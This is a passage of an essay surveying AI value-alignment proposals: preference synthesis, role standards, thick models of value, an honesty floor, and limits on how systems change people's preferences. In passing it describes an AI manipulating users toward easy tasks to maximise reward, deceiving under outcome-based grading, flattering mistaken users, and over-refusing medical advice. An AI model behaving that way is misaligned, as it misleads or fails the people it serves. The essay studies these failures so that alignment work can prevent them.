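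The machine then combines these judgements into one utility function. If the nurse's craving has a weight of 6 and her wish for health a weight of 5, these two preferences alone favour the cigarette. But if her wish to be rid of the craving halves the craving's weight to 3, health outweighs it. For preferences about what kind of person to be, Armstrong proposed something close to taking the lowest score instead of adding the scores up. A life that scores 9 for kindness and 2 for honesty has a higher total than one that scores 5 for each, but the machine would choose the second because its lowest score is higher. He was also reluctant to let someone's disapproval remove such a preference completely, so the machine might still give some weight to the love of music that the man is ashamed of.

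Armstrong's synthesis, which he sketched but did not test, can include anything people have views about, and it gives definite answers once the weights are set. But those answers depend on which situations he counts as reasonable and how far he lets one preference change another. He admitted that some of these choices were arbitrary, and hoped that people's own preferences about the method would correct them. This is least likely to work for people whose views about their own preferences are bad. If some things are wrong whatever anyone thinks, a faithful synthesis of a cruel man's judgements could still be terrible.

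### Reasons and roles

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that we should be aiming for a single utility function at all. They identify four assumptions behind most research on aligning AI systems with human values:

1. People roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
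2. To be rational is to maximise expected utility, and designers should hold AI systems to this standard.
3. A system serves one person by satisfying her preferences as far as possible.
4. A system serves many people by satisfying their combined preferences as far as possible.

Against the first two, they repeat many complaints that economists and philosophers had made about bias and incompleteness. They add that "preferred" is a thin concept, which ranks an option without describing it. Concepts such as "helpful", "healthy" and "funny" are thick, because they describe a thing as well as evaluate it. People form their preferences from thick judgements. An assistant that is told only that the nurse preferred one flat to another can't tell what she would think of a third, but if it is also told that she chose the first because it was quiet, it can guess that she won't want a flat above a bar.

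Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a decision in three steps. The woman with offers in Oslo and Lima would first evaluate each job for career and for friendship. She would then weigh these evaluations against each other as far as she can, which may leave the two jobs unranked. Finally, she would choose using whatever ranking she has. A machine could infer her evaluations from her decisions, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think decisions alone may reveal too little. They suggest also drawing on language models, since these often use words like "helpful" correctly.

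If we can add evaluations freely, this model will fit any choices, just as an unlimited set of utility functions fits any transitive ranking. No choice could refute it unless someone specifies in advance which evaluations a person makes, so for now it is a framework for describing people.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet the standards that go with its social role. A program that sorts images can have a fixed objective, because people are usually willing to trade their values off against each other within such a narrow task. A general assistant should instead meet the standard of a good assistant, and everyone with a stake should negotiate what that requires. Such a standard can exclude a preference no matter how strong it is. The manager might badly want to know what the nurse buys, but a good shopping assistant would keep that private. The role also makes clear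 that raters should judge whether a good assistant would have given an answer. The rater who picked the shorter answer so that he could finish his shift had a preference, but he wasn't making that judgment.

An assistant with one objective for all its tasks may have a reason to manipulate people. Suppose it tries to maximise its total reward, and gets 10 for writing an easy shopping list and 4 for comparing pension plans. It then gains 6 whenever it persuades the nurse to ask for a shopping list instead of advice about her pension. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building an assistant that ranks two outcomes only if they involve the same sequence of tasks, and otherwise treats them as incomparable. It would still try to do each task well, but it would have no reason to prefer an easy request to a hard one. Incomparability, which is awkward for the usual theory, is therefore useful here, though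 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to build such preferences into a system at scale.

Role standards don't impose one theory of value on everything, because a tutor and a shopping assistant can have different standards. How definite those standards are depends on the negotiation. "Be a good assistant" doesn't settle whether to buy the cigarettes, and people who think the nurse should be free to smoke may never agree with people who want the assistant to help her stop. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their work as a critical review and a research agenda, and report no test of negotiated standards.

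### What counts as a value

Some companies also give their chatbots written principles. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that written principles share a fault with preferences, because either can contain anything. They criticise the "indiscriminate flexibility" of preferences, which can record an addiction or a passing fad as easily as a deep commitment. This is the emptiness objection, which they extend to written principles. Suppose a chatbot has the instruction "be helpful", and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could give him the answers so that he passes, refuse so that he learns, or explain the ideas and leave the answers to him. If developers add "be safe" after some accident, the chatbot may start refusing to give any medical advice. These examples are imagined, though, and we would need to know how often real systems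 respond inconsistently to such requests.

Edelman and colleagues want *thick models of value*, which restrict what can count as a value without listing the values people should have. They compare such a model to a grammar, which restricts how we form sentences but leaves us free to choose what we say. They describe four kinds of restriction:

- **Topic or form.** We might count only what people treat as part of living well, and leave out what they want merely as a means, such as wealth.
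- **Practice.** We might count a norm only if a community accepts it, or a value only if someone reached it by grappling with a real moral situation.
- **Fitness.** We might count a norm only if people could justify it to one another.
- **Improvement.** We might count a value only if it improves on another, for instance by explaining when honesty matters more than tact.

These restrictions can conflict. For example, a community may accept a rule that keeps castes apart even though nobody could justify it to the people it excludes. "Thick model of value" therefore names a family of theories, and a designer has to pick one to get claims that could be false.

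Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues tested one of them on the question of how ChatGPT should reply to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. They had a language model interview each participant about what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply. Asking directly what to recommend would probably have split people into two camps, and asking for principles might have produced slogans. In the interviews, some people who first wanted the chatbot to quote the Bible against abortion decided, on reflection, that it should help the girl talk to mentors she trusts. Participants then judged whether someone becomes wiser by moving from one such value to another in that situation. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph" and looked for the values that came out as wisest.

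Edelman and colleagues report that 89 per cent of a representative sample of Americans agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won. That is impressive for such a divisive question, but it doesn't show that a chatbot would act on the winning values, because the method stops before anyone uses them to produce a reply. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Judgements about wisdom can also form a circle, as raters' picks can, so the researchers still need a rule for choosing a winner.

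The interview may also change people's values while trying to discover them. A believer who wants the chatbot to quote scripture because she thinks scripture is true may not agree that she really cared about mentors. The restriction on means raises a similar problem because, as Mill noticed, some people want money for its own sake. The filter is formal if it leaves out wealth only when a person treats it as a means, but if it leaves out wealth whatever she says, the researchers have decided what living well involves.

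Edelman and colleagues also hope to use thick models in markets. An AI intermediary might represent thousands of customers and pay their gym according to how much lasting vitality they gained. Somebody would have to measure vitality in a way the gym couldn't manipulate, which seems no easier than measuring pleasure as Edgeworth conceived it.

### Limits that no preference can lower

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, also reject preferences as the target, but they distrust negotiated standards because people who tolerate bribery could negotiate a standard that permits it. They propose a minimum standard that applies whatever people prefer, with one objective (competence) and three constraints (factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness).

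A competent system solves the user's actual problem, and developers would grade it by results, such as whether a patient recovers, rather than by approval. They would test its accuracy partly by scoring its forecasts, and its honesty by checking whether its stated confidence matches the model's internal probabilities. The system may not give up a constraint to do a task better, and it refuses any task it can't do within all three constraints.

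The constraint on honesty matters because grading by results can reward deception. Suppose the nurse is more likely to finish a course of nicotine patches if her assistant exaggerates how well they work. A system graded only on whether she stops smoking would learn to exaggerate. Kazeev and Phan forbid this even when it would help her. Their rule is specific enough to be wrong, and many utilitarians would say it is wrong in this case.

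Above the floor, they let systems adapt to people's values, for instance on how to weigh economic growth against conservation. They also define success by the user's goal. A competent assistant buys the cigarettes if the nurse's goal is to smoke, but not if her goal is to stop. The floor doesn't help determine which goal she has.

Kazeev and Phan's evidence against following preferences is uneven. They cite a European survey in which 68 per cent agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but people who believe this may still hate bribery. Their evidence from Iraq and Lebanon is stronger, since fewer than half of respondents there thought that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. They also rely on research showing that models trained for approval learn to agree with users who are mistaken. They argue from surveys and other people's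 experiments, not from a system they trained to respect the floor.

A critic might say that the floor reflects Western values. Kazeev and Phan accept that any defence of it belongs to a tradition, but reply that each part has an external standard. Accuracy depends on the facts, competence on results, honesty on what the system represents as true, and lawfulness on whether rules apply predictably to everyone. These standards make the floor easier to measure but, as with cholesterol in Railton's example, being measurable doesn't show that it should override what people want. Kazeev and Phan's better argument is that people can pursue almost any goal more successfully with accurate information and predictable rules, though they admit this doesn't guarantee honesty in every case.

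The floor may also exclude less than they hope. They don't want AI systems to endorse hitting children, but they note that corporal punishment at home is lawful in over 130 jurisdictions. A system could meet the constraint on accuracy by describing the harm that hitting does. A parent might accept that description and still favour the practice for the sake of obedience. The system would need a further value, such as concern for the child's interests, to refuse to endorse it.

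### When a system changes what people want

An assistant that talks to the nurse every day will probably affect what she wants. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) think designers should govern this influence instead of treating her preferences as fixed. They cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, in which changing the posts people saw altered the emotions they expressed. Expressed emotions aren't preferences, but years of personalised recommendations very likely change people's preferences too.

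Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments about who one is, and abstract values. A system would try to improve a person's well-being over a whole period while respecting five constraints:

- It keeps conflict between the layers below a set limit.
- At the end of the period, her dissatisfaction with how things went is below a set limit.
- Her preferences stay close to what they would have been under some comparison policy.
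- It doesn't increase the factual errors on which her preferences depend.
- The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it tries to keep her options open.

A ranking of what she wants now can't express these constraints, because they concern how her preferences change. The constraints also have to be used together. A system could satisfy the second by making her want whatever it had done, which the third is meant to prevent.

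Suppose we score someone's taste for long books from 0 to 1. Without a recommender system, the score would have stayed at 0.8, but with one it falls to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 over three months. The differences from 0.8 are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.6. If the designers allow a total of 0.5, the recommender has broken the constraint.

Because this formula adds up the differences at every step, a single lasting change of 0.1 uses up the whole allowance in five months, no matter how much the person welcomes it. If the comparison were with no help at all, the loss of the nurse's craving would also count as a large influence. Kanwal and Tran recognise this second problem. They say that the right comparison depends on the context, such as a human tutor for educational software, and that leaving people alone is a poor standard in cases like addiction. But to choose the comparison, designers have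 to judge which changes would be good for the nurse.

They can't avoid this judgement by requiring a policy to be safe on every view. Micah Carroll and colleagues considered approving only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing by all the preferences a person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes that test, and Kanwal and Tran think applying it would often lead to doing nothing.

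The limit on conflict is doubtful too. A woman torn between her work and her children may have good reason to stay torn, and she could achieve coherence by caring less about her children. Kanwal and Tran's other constraints might prevent this, but only if the designers set the limits correctly.

Kanwal and Tran criticise Edelman and colleagues for describing coherent values without giving mechanisms that would produce them. Their own framework is more mathematical but leaves open how to divide the layers, how to measure conflict and how much influence to allow. Depending on how strict the limits are, almost any policy would pass or hardly any would. They want the system to improve well-being, which includes both flourishing and the satisfaction of preferences, but they don't define it further. They openly acknowledge these gaps and report no experiment.

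### What a ranking can still do

A defender of preferences can reply that these critics have considered only rankings of simple outcomes. We can rank full outcomes, which include what people promised, which roles they held and why they acted, just as Sen distinguished taking an apple from taking the last apple. Such a ranking can also reflect a person's reasons for valuing something. Someone who values honesty only because it creates trust will be indifferent to it when nobody could ever find out, while someone who values it for itself will still prefer it.

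This is a good reply to the claim that preferences *can't* represent roles or reasons. Edelman and colleagues mostly accept it, but they object that the set of outcomes becomes impractically large. With only 20 yes-or-no facts about a situation, there are over a million possible outcomes and about 550 billion pairs to compare. No one can answer that many questions, so a machine needs a shorter rule about which facts matter and why, which is the kind of structure the critics want to add. Most people have also never thought about most of these pairs. The nurse may have no preference about some strange case until she works one out from her reasons. The machine then has to understand those reasons before it can predict her ranking.

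A second defence is that designers of richer theories impose their own values. Harsanyi wanted a person's own preferences to settle what is good for her, whereas Sotala favours liking over wanting, and Kanwal and Tran favour coherence. Edelman and colleagues answer that preference methods aren't neutral either. Nobody can ask about every comparison, so researchers have to choose their questions. They might test for integrity by asking whether someone would keep a promise under pressure, but they would think to ask this only if they already had some idea of what integrity is.

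They are right that somebody's judgement enters either way. But if badly chosen questions miss something the nurse cares about, she can correct this by raising it herself, whereas a filter can discard what she says. This is a reason to let people inspect and challenge whatever structure a system uses, as Edelman and colleagues also recommend.

The dispute also depends on what we ask a machine to follow. In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel compared a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests, and moral values as possible targets. Suppose the nurse tells her shopping assistant to order "the usual". If it follows her instruction literally, it repeats last week's order, including the cigarettes. If it follows her intention, it may realise that she meant only the food. If it follows her preferences, the order may depend on whether it goes by what she has bought or by what she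 would want on reflection, a distinction Gabriel also draws. If it follows her interests, it leaves out the cigarettes whatever she wants. If it follows moral values, it must also consider other people and whether it has any right to overrule her.

Gabriel favoured an approach based on moral principles, which would determine the role of the other targets. He thought designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair, and that they didn't have to find the one true morality first. A defender of preferences can agree with this and still think that a music player should play what people like.

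A designer can't avoid these questions by building a machine that only follows instructions. If the nurse tells it on Sunday never to buy her cigarettes, then orders a packet from it on Monday, it can't obey both instructions.
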